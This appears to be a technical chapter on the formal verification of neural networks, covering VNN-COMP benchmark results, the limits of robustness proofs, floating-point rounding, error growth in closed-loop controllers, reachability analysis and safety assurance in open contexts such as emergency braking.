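The competition, VNN-COMP, gives all tools the same problems on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The table lists a selection of benchmarks, with the network sizes from 2025 and the number of problems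 that α,β-CROWN solved.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers, 2 to 3 layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
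| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image generator has about 900 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved nearly all of the generator problems and fewer than two thirds of the transformer ones. Only five of the generator's inputs can vary, so a verifier can feasibly split the input box into smaller ones. Halving all five ranges gives 32 boxes, while halving the transformers' 3,072 ranges would give more than 10^924.

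Having many inputs also makes the bounds looser. If a neuron adds five inputs with weights of 1, and each input can move by 1/255, the sum moves by at most 0.02. With 3,072 inputs it can move by 12, so it is far more likely that the sum can change sign, making the neuron unstable.

Other factors confound the comparison. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than ReLU. The benchmark's designers also removed the transformer problems that a basic CROWN-like method could already solve, and did much the same for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Some VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel vary, so the effective number of inputs is often far below 150,528, which weakens VGG-16 as a counterexample to the rule about inputs.

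In total, α,β-CROWN solved 3,181 of 3,448 problems (92%) in 2025 and 3,409 of 3,618 (94%) in 2026. Image classifiers account for 200 of the 209 problems it left unsolved in 2026. The success rates depend heavily on which problems are included. The sentence classifier alone supplies 30% of the 2026 total, and people only propose a network as a benchmark if it is small or otherwise manageable.

Tests done to prepare a 2026 benchmark give a better picture of how often verification fails on one kind of task. α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 properties for each of six image classifiers that had been trained to make proofs easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5%. For one wide network on the CIFAR-10 images, with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, it ran out of time on 14%. That network classified 85% of the test images correctly, and the verifier proved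 60% to be both correct and robust. The true share that is both could be from 60% to 75%, depending on the unfinished cases.

Training for provability lowers accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 57% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could certify about 35%. Ordinary classifiers, which come without any proof, get more than 95% right.

A problem also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample to the property. For the sentence classifier in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to 662. For a set of traffic-sign classifiers, it found counterexamples in 36 of 45 problems and proved no properties. A high share of solved problems therefore reflects well on the verifier, but the network may still violate many of the properties.

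Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. In 2025 one benchmark consisted of 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof was probably a mistake. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. Without hidden counterexamples, such errors can go unnoticed. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's proofs may well be correct, but the benchmark's designers warn that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they filtered out most problems with known counterexamples.

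The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems in the main track with no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. In the longer term, the organisers aim to make verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check, so that trust in a result no longer depends on who or what wrote the verifier.

Verification methods still mostly cannot handle language models. The competition's established language benchmark, the sentence classifier, has 4,000 parameters. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the classifier uses 30 of them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. To build the input set, the designers reworded a sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting numbers. The proof covers every point in that box, but not the language model that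 produced the numbers. Other rewordings may fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

None of the benchmarks described in 2026 involves verifying a property of a model that writes text. Researchers have begun to aim at larger models, and *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by the developers of NeuralSAT, is described in its subtitle as a step towards verifying large GPT models. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions.

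### What a proof of robustness means

A proof of local robustness covers one box around one input. Proving it for 200 test images gives 200 boxes, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them. The boxes also tend to be tiny. In one competition benchmark, a camera moves through a room, and the properties to be verified allow it to shift by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of these 100 problems in 2026, but a robot driving through the room would move the camera much further than the properties allow.

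Real-world changes don't resemble boxes either. *Science of Safe AI* notes that research on attacks against vision systems often limits how much each pixel can change, whereas practical disturbances come from rain, fog or someone altering the scene. Fog changes most pixels by a lot, in a coordinated way. A box large enough to contain a foggy version of a photograph would also contain a huge number of images that look nothing like the original. Some of these would show something else, so the property would rightly be false.

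Proofs can cover a whole operating range when the inputs are few. The ACAS Xu properties hold for ranges of distance, angle and speed, and the safety certificates in the competition have between two and six inputs, so a verifier can check the entire bounded region at once. With photographs, nobody can write a formula for the set of inputs that matters, such as all images of a stop sign.

The missing formula also limits what can be proved about the output. Local robustness only requires the network's answer throughout the box to match its answer at the centre. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, a proof of robustness guarantees that it will keep making that mistake after small changes to the image. Researchers partly address this by counting only test images for which a person has supplied the correct label, as in the 60% figure above. The answer at the centre can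 then be checked against the label, and for very small boxes it is reasonable to assume that the correct answer is the same throughout.

More elaborate properties often have the same limitation. In the image-generator benchmark, one network draws a car at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture, so a proof shows only that the two networks agree. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to study circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers believe are responsible for some behaviour. They give a circuit and the full network the same inputs and prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other over a whole region of inputs. This improves on checking samples, since they found that circuits selected by sampling could stop matching the network after minute changes to the input, but a circuit that matches the network also reproduces its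 errors.

A bound on a network's output can be turned into a bound on its error when the correct answer, or the conditions it must satisfy, can be written mathematically. One benchmark contains networks that predict where a record sits in a database. The correct position is known, so the verifier can prove that the prediction is never off by more than a stated amount. Another contains networks that propose settings for a power grid. The grid must obey known equations, and the benchmark's designers built these into the network so that its output includes the size of any violation. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 194 problems in the group that includes the database networks and 68 of the 69 power-grid problems. There is no comparable mathematical specification for whether a picture shows a pedestrian.

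### The formula and the running program

All these proofs concern a formula with exact numbers. The program that runs in a car or a data centre uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, every whole number up to $2^{53}$ (about 9 quadrillion) is exact, but the next number after that is $2^{53} + 2$. A computer that adds from left to right therefore gets

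$$2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad 2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1 = 1 .$$

The exact answer is 1 in both cases. In the left-hand sum, rounding swallows the 1 before the subtraction takes place.

Every neuron computes a sum, usually without a specified order for the additions. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once, and it may differ between runs.

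Some verifiers already account for their own rounding by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval can still miss the running program's output, as the sum above shows. A verifier that uses the right-hand order never has to round and gets the interval from 1 to 1. This bounds the exact sum as tightly as possible, but a program that uses the left-hand order returns 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had used the left-hand order, its first step would have given the interval from $2^{53}$ to $2^{53} + 2$, and its final interval, 0 to 2, would have contained both results.

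They prove in general that if a machine may add numbers in any order, there are always inputs and an order of addition for the verifier such that the verifier's interval misses a possible output. CROWN has the same weakness, because it evaluates its final formulas with interval arithmetic. Verifying with exact arithmetic would not help either, since the deployed program would still perform a different calculation.

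One can repair the lower bound by adding the numbers in the order that makes the program's output smallest, and the upper bound by using the order that makes it largest. Finding these orders is hard. Szász and colleagues show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest, which seems a natural candidate, fails for some inputs, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

In an ordinary network, the discrepancies are normally tiny and matter only where two scores are almost equal. They can be much larger in a network designed to exploit them, and none of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested could detect every such network they built.

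The competition encountered the harmless version of the problem in 2025, when the organisers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, and so could violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one with exact checking and one that allowed a discrepancy of one millionth. The looser check accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more of the claimed proofs, and the number of wrong answers in the main track rose from 62 to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, a sampling-based tool whose developer describes its proofs as unsound, but the count for the other six tools also rose, from 7 to 58.

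For 2026 the organisers fixed the version of the software that decides whether a counterexample is valid. A counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. They acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but doesn't establish which answer is right in such borderline cases, because the reference program also rounds its calculations.

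Szász and colleagues describe what a solution would require but do not offer a finished one. If the deployed program always adds in the same order, a verifier can use the same order, precision and rounding rules, so that its bounds hold for the program as well as for the formula. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers have a set number of digits after the point and the rounding error has a known limit. Either way, the proof applies to a particular program on a particular kind of machine, and a new graphics card or an updated library can invalidate it.

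## Carrying a bound through time and across components

A proof about one evaluation of a network covers only one time step. A controller evaluates its model many times a second, and each state depends on the one before, so an error at one step carries into the next.

### How an error grows from step to step

Let $x_t$ be the true state of a machine at step $t$, such as its position, and let $f$ be the true rule for the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. A learned model $s$ predicts the states $z_{t+1} = s(z_t)$. Suppose that a one-step error bound holds, $|s(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every state in some range, and that $f$ has the rate limit $L$. The error $e_t = |z_t - x_t|$ then satisfies

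$$e_{t+1} = |s(z_t) - f(x_t)| \;\le\; |s(z_t) - f(z_t)| + |f(z_t) - f(x_t)| \;\le\; \varepsilon + L\,e_t .$$

Each step adds at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the earlier error by at most $L$. If the starting state is known exactly, the error after $T$ steps is

$$e_T \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1},$$

or $\varepsilon T$ if $L = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limits are as follows.

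| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 | no limit |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows. With $f(x) = 1.2x$ and $s(x) = 1.2x + 0.01$, the error does grow this fast, so no formula could give a tighter bound in the last row without further assumptions. Making the model ten times as accurate only delays an error of 0.26 from step 10 to about step 22. The recursion also stops being valid once a predicted state leaves the range in which $\varepsilon$ holds, which would usually happen long before the error reached 455.

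A system with $L < 1$ is contracting, which means any two states move closer together at every step. A single calculation can then bound the error for all future time. If $L = 0.8$ and each step adds at most 0.01 of error, an error of at most 0.05 now is at most $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.05$ after the next step and after every later step. Feedback can make a system contracting. Without control, a state that follows $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ grows by 20% per step, but a controller that sets $u_t = -0.4x_t$ reduces the factor to 0.8.

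A value of $L$ above 1 does not prove that errors grow, because $L$ depends on how we measure distance. For example, a state can have two parts that follow $a_{t+1} = 0.5a_t + b_t$ and $b_{t+1} = 0.5b_t$. If distance means the larger of the two differences, then $L = 1.5$, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the formula allows an error of about 13 million after 50 steps. The actual error never exceeds 0.02 in $b$ or 0.06 in $a$. Counting differences in $b$ four times as heavily gives $L = 0.75$ and a fixed bound that holds for any number of steps. For a complicated machine, finding such a distance can be the hardest part of the proof.

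In a chaotic system, small errors grow whichever distance is used to measure them. One example is a sequence in which each number x between 0 and 1 is followed by 2x if x is below 0.5, and by 2(1 − x) otherwise. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on. Starting from 0.301, it stays close to the first sequence initially, but after nine steps it is at 0.112 while the first is at 0.4. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller delays this divergence by only about ten steps. An error bound of 1 always holds because the numbers stay between 0 and 1, but it gives no information about the particular sequence.

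Fresh measurements can keep the error bounded where contraction fails. With $L = 1.2$ and a sensor reading accurate to 0.02 every ten steps, the error never exceeds $1.2^{10} \times 0.02 + 0.26 = 0.38$. This bound holds as long as the sensor keeps delivering readings that accurate.

### Reachable sets and the wrapping effect

Safety proofs usually track a set of states instead of one prediction and its error. The reachable set at step $t$ contains every state the system could be in, given any permitted initial state and disturbances. If no reachable set up to step $T$ contains an unsafe state, the system is safe through step $T$. Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers enclose them in simple shapes, such as boxes, and compute each enclosure from the previous one.

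Enclosing the possible states in a box at each step adds slack. Suppose the states fill a square, and the system rotates it by 45° about its centre at each step. The true set stays the same size, but an upright box around the tilted square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide, and the next step rotates that whole box, including its empty corners. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, while the box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Smaller steps make it worse here: a full turn in steps of 1° makes the box about 480 times as wide.

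Shapes that fit more closely than a box reduce the slack. A parallelogram, for example, could turn with the square and add no slack. Zonotopes generalise parallelograms to more sides and dimensions. Verifiers can also carry linear functions of the starting state across several steps, much as CROWN carries them across the layers of a network, and convert them to a box only at the end. They can also split the starting set into pieces and follow each separately.

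*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that combines splitting with linear formulas, and compares it with five other tools on 12 tasks from an annual competition for systems with neural network controllers. Four of the required properties appear to be false, because random simulations violated them. The table shows the other eight.

| Task | State variables | Steps | Tools with a proof, of six | Fastest proof |
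|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating arm | 4 | 20 | 5 | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 4 | 13 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 | 2.4 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 2 | 265 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 2 | 7.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 0 | none |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 0 | none |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties, more than any other tool. On the unicycle and navigation tasks it was slower than CORA, a tool that uses zonotopes. Akinwande and colleagues suspect the wrapping effect caused the slowdown, because CLIPPER uses boxes and the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns.

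These proofs start from small sets. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's tasks, which were the same in 2025 and 2026. The unicycle starts in a square with sides of 0.05, with a range of 0.01 in both heading and speed. Covering a 10 by 10 area, every heading and speeds up to 2 would take about 5 billion boxes of that size. At 13 seconds each, the proofs would take about 2,100 years on one machine. Larger boxes might work for some of the area, but they also add more slack.

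The proofs in the table also apply to discrete-time versions of the tasks. The original tasks run in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues approximate the motion with steps, $x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k)\,\Delta t$, where $f$ is now the rate of change. The approximation can behave differently from the original system. For example, a frictionless oscillator that turns by one radian per second keeps its energy constant, but its approximation with steps of 0.1 s gains 64% in 50 steps. Extending a proof to continuous time therefore also requires a bound on this difference.

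*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) handles both kinds of time. Its largest example is a simulated swarm of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. The method enclosed the swarm's states over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in about 0.2 seconds of computing. In the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the range found in 100,000 simulations. Since simulations can miss extreme cases, the enclosure may be closer to the true range than this ratio suggests. The number of variables matters less than how strongly they act on each other. An arm with ten joints has only 40 variables, but the enclosure for its tip was 75% to 96% wider than the simulated range. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced this excess width to roughly 50%.

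Longer periods remain difficult. For a single quadrotor with a neural controller in continuous time, the enclosure's volume was typically 1.9 times the simulated one over the standard period and 18.6 times over a period five times as long. The second figure excludes the runs whose enclosure became infinite, which were up to 42% of the total. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the 18.6 to 6.2 and the 42% to 24%. Shen and Chou also train models and controllers with a penalty for large enclosures, which makes the enclosures much tighter but slightly reduces accuracy.

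Their guarantee holds for the learned dynamics, and the real quadrotor may move differently. Given a one-step error bound $\varepsilon$, for instance from a kernel method, we can close this gap by widening the enclosure by $\varepsilon$ at every step. The widened sets contain the real trajectory whenever the assumptions behind $\varepsilon$ hold, but the extra width then grows like any other error. *Learning Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems for Formal Uncertainty Propagation and Probabilistic Evaluation* (Amorese and Lahijanian, 2026) has the same gap. It lets the starting state follow a bell curve and bounds the probability that the learned system, rather than the real one, is in a given region at a given time.

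### Two components that feed each other

In a chain where each component passes its output only to the next, finite errors stay finite. In a loop they may not. Suppose an aircraft steers itself along a runway by camera. One component estimates the distance from the centreline, and its error $e_1$ grows as the aircraft moves away from the centre, where it had few training pictures. The other component steers, and the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $e_2$, grows with the estimation error. In metres,

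$$e_1 \le 0.5\,e_2 + 0.1, \qquad e_2 \le 1.5\,e_1 + 0.1 .$$

The factors 0.5 and 1.5 are the components' gains. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives $e_1 \le 0.75\,e_1 + 0.15$, so $0.25\,e_1 \le 0.15$ and $e_1 \le 0.6$. It follows that $e_2 \le 1$. With gains $g_1$ and $g_2$ and added errors $d_1$ and $d_2$, the same steps give

$$e_1 \le \frac{d_1 + g_1 d_2}{1 - g_1 g_2} \quad \text{if } g_1 g_2 < 1 .$$

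The requirement $g_1 g_2 < 1$ is the small-gain condition. It limits the product, so one gain may exceed 1 if the other is small enough.

Suppose a cheaper camera raises the first gain to 1.2. The product of the gains is then 1.8, and the substitution gives $e_1 \le 1.8\,e_1 + 0.22$, which holds for every positive error and so puts no limit on $e_1$. Each component still has its own bound. For example, if the aircraft is within 1 m of the centreline, the estimate is off by at most 1.3 m. But if both components perform as badly as their bounds allow, an estimation error of 0.1 m grows to 0.4 m after one trip round the loop and to more than 12 m after six. Because the gains describe worst cases, the aircraft may still stay on the runway when the condition fails, but the bounds no longer prove that it will.

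Errors can grow in a system even when every pair of its components satisfies the condition. Suppose each of three components passes its error to the other two with a gain of 0.6. Any two of them satisfy the condition, since $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ is less than 1. With all three connected, an equal error $e$ in each can become $0.6e + 0.6e = 1.2e$ one step later. Adding a third component to a working pair can therefore invalidate the pair's guarantee, even if the original two are unchanged.

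### When components may rely on each other

Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers prove things about components separately. Each component comes with a conditional promise. For the aircraft with the better camera, the two promises are:

- If the aircraft is within 1 m of the centreline, the next estimate is within 0.6 m of the truth.
- If the estimate is within 0.6 m of the truth, the aircraft is within 1 m of the centreline at the next step.

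A team can replace the estimator without repeating the steering proof, provided the new estimator meets the same guarantee. However, the argument looks circular, since the estimator's guarantee and the steering guarantee depend on each other.

The words "next" and "at the next step" make the argument legitimate. If both limits hold at the start, then by induction they hold one step later, two steps later, and so on. The induction also shows that $e_1$ is finite, which justifies subtracting $0.75\,e_1$ from both sides in the small-gain calculation.

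Without a delay, the circular argument may not establish a bound. Suppose each of two components instantly copies the other's error. Each error is then zero if the other is, but both errors could just as well be 5. The proof needs both a delay and initial errors within the limits, because with a delay alone, two components that start with errors of 5 pass them back and forth forever.

Li and colleagues observe that assume-guarantee frameworks treat assumptions as provable statements. That works for the steering guarantee, which depends on another component that has its own guarantee. But the estimator also depends on camera images of the runway, and there is no guarantee about the runway. In the 104 papers they surveyed, Li and colleagues found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often too vague.

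### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tackled this problem for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. The aircraft's state has two variables, the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$. A neural network estimates both from a picture, and the formula $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$ turns the estimates into a steering angle. The original pictures are in colour and measure 200 by 360 pixels, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). The network receives a grey version of 8 by 16 pixels, but even these 128 numbers are too many to divide the input range into small cells. As with stop signs, no formula describes which combinations of pixel values look like a runway.

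Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a generator, to draw the view from any given state. They used 10,000 simulated pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway and a method in which the generator learns to produce pictures that another network cannot tell from the real ones. The generator also has two latent variables, which are extra inputs that let it draw different pictures for the same state, for example with more or less of a centreline dash in view. To make the proof feasible, they then trained a simpler network to imitate this generator. The proof has four steps:

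1. Connect the generator to the controller. The result is one network that turns four numbers, the two state variables and the two latent variables, into a steering angle.
2. Divide the states into 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in total.
3. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values.
4. Use the equations of motion to enclose the possible next states in a box, and record every cell that the box touches.

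Searching backwards from the runway's edge shows which cells are safe. The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis is inconclusive when the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, probably because it has too little room to turn. Searching forwards gives a result that holds for all time. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centre and stops changing after 16 seconds. Once a step adds no new cells, no later step can. Rounding up to whole cells enlarges the set at each step, but the steering shrinks it enough to compensate.

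All of this applies only to images the generator can produce. Its four inputs define at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, so a real image will almost never lie exactly on it. Katz and colleagues expected this and measured the distance from each training image to the closest one the generator can produce for the same state. A distance of 1 equals changing one pixel from white to black.

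Such distances could in principle extend the proof. If every real picture were within a distance $r$ of a generated one, and the steering angle changed by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then widening each range in step 3 by $Kr$ would cover the real pictures too. A verifier can bound $K$, but $r$ has the same weakness as a rate limit estimated from readings, since the next picture may be farther away than any of the 10,000. This matters in practice. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequences of disturbances to the pictures which could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway.

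A poor generator can make a proof easier, because the controller has fewer kinds of pictures to fail on. Katz and colleagues trained one simplified generator that seemed to draw only views from between the centreline dashes, and they rejected it. A proof based on it could have been valid without covering any picture with a dash in view. In the version they kept, they also narrowed the range of the latent variables, because extreme values produced odd-looking pictures, and checked that this hardly affected the measured distances.

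More recent work has made larger cases feasible. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle using 32-by-32-pixel greyscale camera images. The state again has two variables, distance and speed, which the paper divides into 10,000 cells. An earlier method left 38% of the cells undecided. The new method decided all of them, proving 6,536 safe and finding a simulated run that failed in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, almost all of it for the cells that the earlier method could not decide. The failures also depend on the image generator, since a picture that causes a simulated crash may be one that no camera would take.

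For colour pictures, they replace the latent variables with physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers a definite set of conditions, whereas a range of −0.8 to 0.8 for an arbitrary latent variable has no clear meaning. The proof allows the conditions to change at every step, twenty times a second, which is more often than real lighting normally changes. After 550 hours, the verification had decided 82% of the cells.

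That result uses a fairly simple network to read the distance from the picture. A larger network cut the average error from 38 cm to 17 cm, but in about ten hours of computing the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the simple one. An engineer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept less accurate distance estimates. The colour generator reproduces unseen pictures better than older generators do, but those pictures come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

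## Open contexts: when the conditions of use cannot be listed

For the braking car, two readings from a dry test track gave a proven range of 7.7 m to 13.4 m for the stopping distance from 12 m/s. Now suppose the car is driven on a public road, where there may be rain or frost, and that water halves the braking force and ice cuts it to a seventh.

| Surface | Speed lost per second | Stopping distance from 12 m/s | Inside the proven range? |
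|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 m/s | 10.3 m | yes |
| Wet | 3.5 m/s | 20.6 m | no |
| Ice | 1 m/s | 72 m | no |

The stopping distance depends on grip as well as speed and is given by $F(x, a) = x^2/(2a)$, where $a$ is the speed the car loses per second. Every test took place at $a = 7$, so the bound applies only to $F(x, 7)$. Grip is a hidden variable, meaning that it affects the output but is not an input to the model.

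On a wet road, both assumptions behind the bound are false. The reading of 7.1 m at 10 m/s is 7.2 m short of the wet distance, but the noise limit allows an error of only 0.3 m. Above 10.5 m/s, the wet distance also grows faster than the rate limit of 3 m per m/s. Checking the track data would not expose either problem, because the readings agree with each other. More dry tests would only narrow the range around 10.3 m and leave the wet distance further outside it.

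### Repairing the bound for a wet road

An engineer who knows about wet roads can widen the noise limit, add the surface as an input, or exclude wet roads from the claim.

Widening the noise limit means treating the effect of the surface as measurement error. From 14 m/s the car needs 14 m to stop when the track is dry and 28 m when it is wet, so $E$ has to rise from 0.3 m to 14 m, and $L$ has to rise to 4. With the same two readings, the bound on the stopping distance from 12 m/s then runs from 0 to 29 m. Covering ice as well requires an $E$ of 84 m and an $L$ of 14, which raises the upper limit to 119 m. A car that relied on this bound at 12 m/s (43 km/h) would start to brake 119 m before every obstacle.

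That much caution has its own dangers. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) use automatic emergency braking as their running example and point out that braking wrongly can also cause severe harm. Even 84 m is not enough for every road. On an icy slope steeper than about 10%, the downhill pull of gravity exceeds the braking force and the car never stops, so no finite noise limit covers this case.

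Adding the surface as an input keeps the bound narrow but requires more data. With speed as the only input, 43 tests guarantee an error of at most 1 m up to 20 m/s. With grip as a second input, the same calculation gives about 15,000 tests for surfaces between dry and wet, and about 1.3 million if the range includes ice. Most of the increase comes from ice, where a small change in grip changes the distance a lot. An engineer who trusts the formula $x^2/(2a)$ needs far fewer tests, but the car then needs a value for $a$.

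Suppose a sensor measures $a$ to within 0.5 m/s per second. On the dry road, the stopping distance from 12 m/s is then between 9.6 m and 11.1 m. On ice it is between 48 m and 144 m. The stopping distance also depends on the grip of the road ahead, which the tyres have not touched yet, so the car would probably have to estimate it from camera images. That takes another learned model, which needs its own error bound.

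Excluding wet roads makes the claim true again without more data: "on a dry, level road, the car stops from 12 m/s within 13.4 m". But the claim no longer covers rainy days, and someone or something has to notice when the road stops being dry. A report of dry weather is not enough, since a leaking pipe can leave a sheet of ice on an otherwise dry road.

### A condition that nobody has named

Each of these repairs starts with a person who has thought of wet roads. Suppose some other condition $h$ also affects the stopping distance, and that it happened to have the same value $h_0$ in every test. Then

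$$F_M(x, h) = \frac{x^2}{14} + M\,|h - h_0|$$

fits the tests equally well for every value of $M$. This is worse than the software fault between 12.2 and 12.3 m/s. A finer grid of speeds would eventually expose that fault, but tests at $h_0$ carry no information about $M$, however many there are.

To widen the noise limit enough, the engineer would need a figure for the effect of $h$. To add $h$ as an input, the engineer would need a way to measure it, and to exclude it, the engineer would have to mention it. A blanket exclusion, which assumes that all conditions match those of the test day, would rest on a false assumption because no two days match in every respect. Nobody can check whether the assumption is close enough to true without knowing which differences matter.

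A well-chosen input can still cover causes that nobody listed. Rain, wet leaves, spilled diesel and worn tyres all lengthen the stopping distance by reducing grip. A car that could measure grip directly would account for all of them, including any its designers never considered.

Causal models make this kind of reasoning explicit by recording which quantities affect which others. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes using such a model to define when a system can operate safely. The model combines causal links, logical constraints and probabilities in a form that a machine can check. For the car, it might contain a path from rain to grip to stopping distance. A brake command that arrives half a second late adds 6 m to the stopping distance at 12 m/s without changing the grip, so it needs a separate path, which the people building the model have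 to think of.

### Why the list stays open

Poddey and colleagues argue that engineers can never list every condition of use for a complex system in an open context. They call a system "perfectly valid" if it carries no risk, and conclude that no complex system in an open context will ever meet this standard. The realistic goal is a valid system, which carries no unreasonable risk.

In their argument, a complete description would have to cover the system's purpose, its context, and the system itself. People cannot fully state what they want from a car, because they have opinions about specific situations and nobody can go through every situation. Designers cannot fully describe a complex system's behaviour either, because it comes from interactions between the system's parts. The three descriptions also depend on each other. For instance, metal structures beside the road matter to a car with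 radar, and heat radiation matters only if the car has a sensor that reacts to it. Fitting a new sensor therefore changes which features of the road the description of the context must include.

Tests can hide the problem, because the people who design them often share the simplifications of the people who designed the system. Engineers who believe that stopping distance depends on speed alone have no reason to test in the rain, so every test confirms their belief. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it more harmful than missing evidence, which at least leaves a visible gap.

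Adding detail later does not restore what an early simplification removed. If the first specification of the car mentions only speed and omits the road surface, the teams that write the software, choose the brakes and plan the tests will all omit it too. Somebody then has to add the road surface to the first specification and redo the work that followed from it.

Poddey and colleagues instead recommend writing down each assumption, collecting evidence for it, and continuing to check it with "assumption monitors" after the product is on sale. For the car, a monitor could compare every ordinary stop with the proven range. If the car takes 15 m to stop from 12 m/s on a damp morning, with nothing in front of it, the monitor reports a violation before anyone gets hurt. Unlike all the repairs above, the monitor works without anyone having to name the cause. But it helps only if the first violation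 happens when no one is in danger. If the car first meets ice while braking for a pedestrian, the monitor reports the violation too late. Poddey and colleagues allow for such cases, noting that some deviations are neither expected nor monitored and are discovered only through an unacceptable loss.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace the difficulty to the complexity of the environment, the task and the model. This complexity creates uncertainty in three places:

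- **Requirements.** Nobody can write down safe behaviour for every situation in city traffic, so the written specification is narrower than what people intend.
- **Performance.** A trained network may react unpredictably to inputs that differ from its training data, or react differently to inputs that are almost the same.
- **The safety argument.** The evidence may be incomplete or out of date, or may not support the conclusion that somebody draws from it.

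They start from a requirement with the same form as a deterministic bound. For a model $M$ with inputs $i$, it reads

$$A(i) \;\Rightarrow\; G(i, M(i)) \quad \text{for every input } i,$$

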